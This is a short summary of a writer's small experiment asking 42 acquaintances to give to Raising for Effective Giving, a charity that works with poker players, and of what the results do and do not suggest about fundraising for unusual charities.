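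A small test suggests that a charity's strangeness may not put off a donor's friends. Filan, in *On running fundraisers for weird charities*, describes writing to 42 acquaintances at Christmas to ask for gifts to Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that persuades poker players to donate. Ten gave a total of $590, or $14.00 for each person contacted. Two similar appeals that Filan found had each raised $14.30 per person. Only one acquaintance raised a concern, that the charity might make gambling look good. But most of the money came from people who already knew something about effective altruism, and asking friends to support a charity that works with poker players differs greatly from asking strangers to help prevent human extinction.
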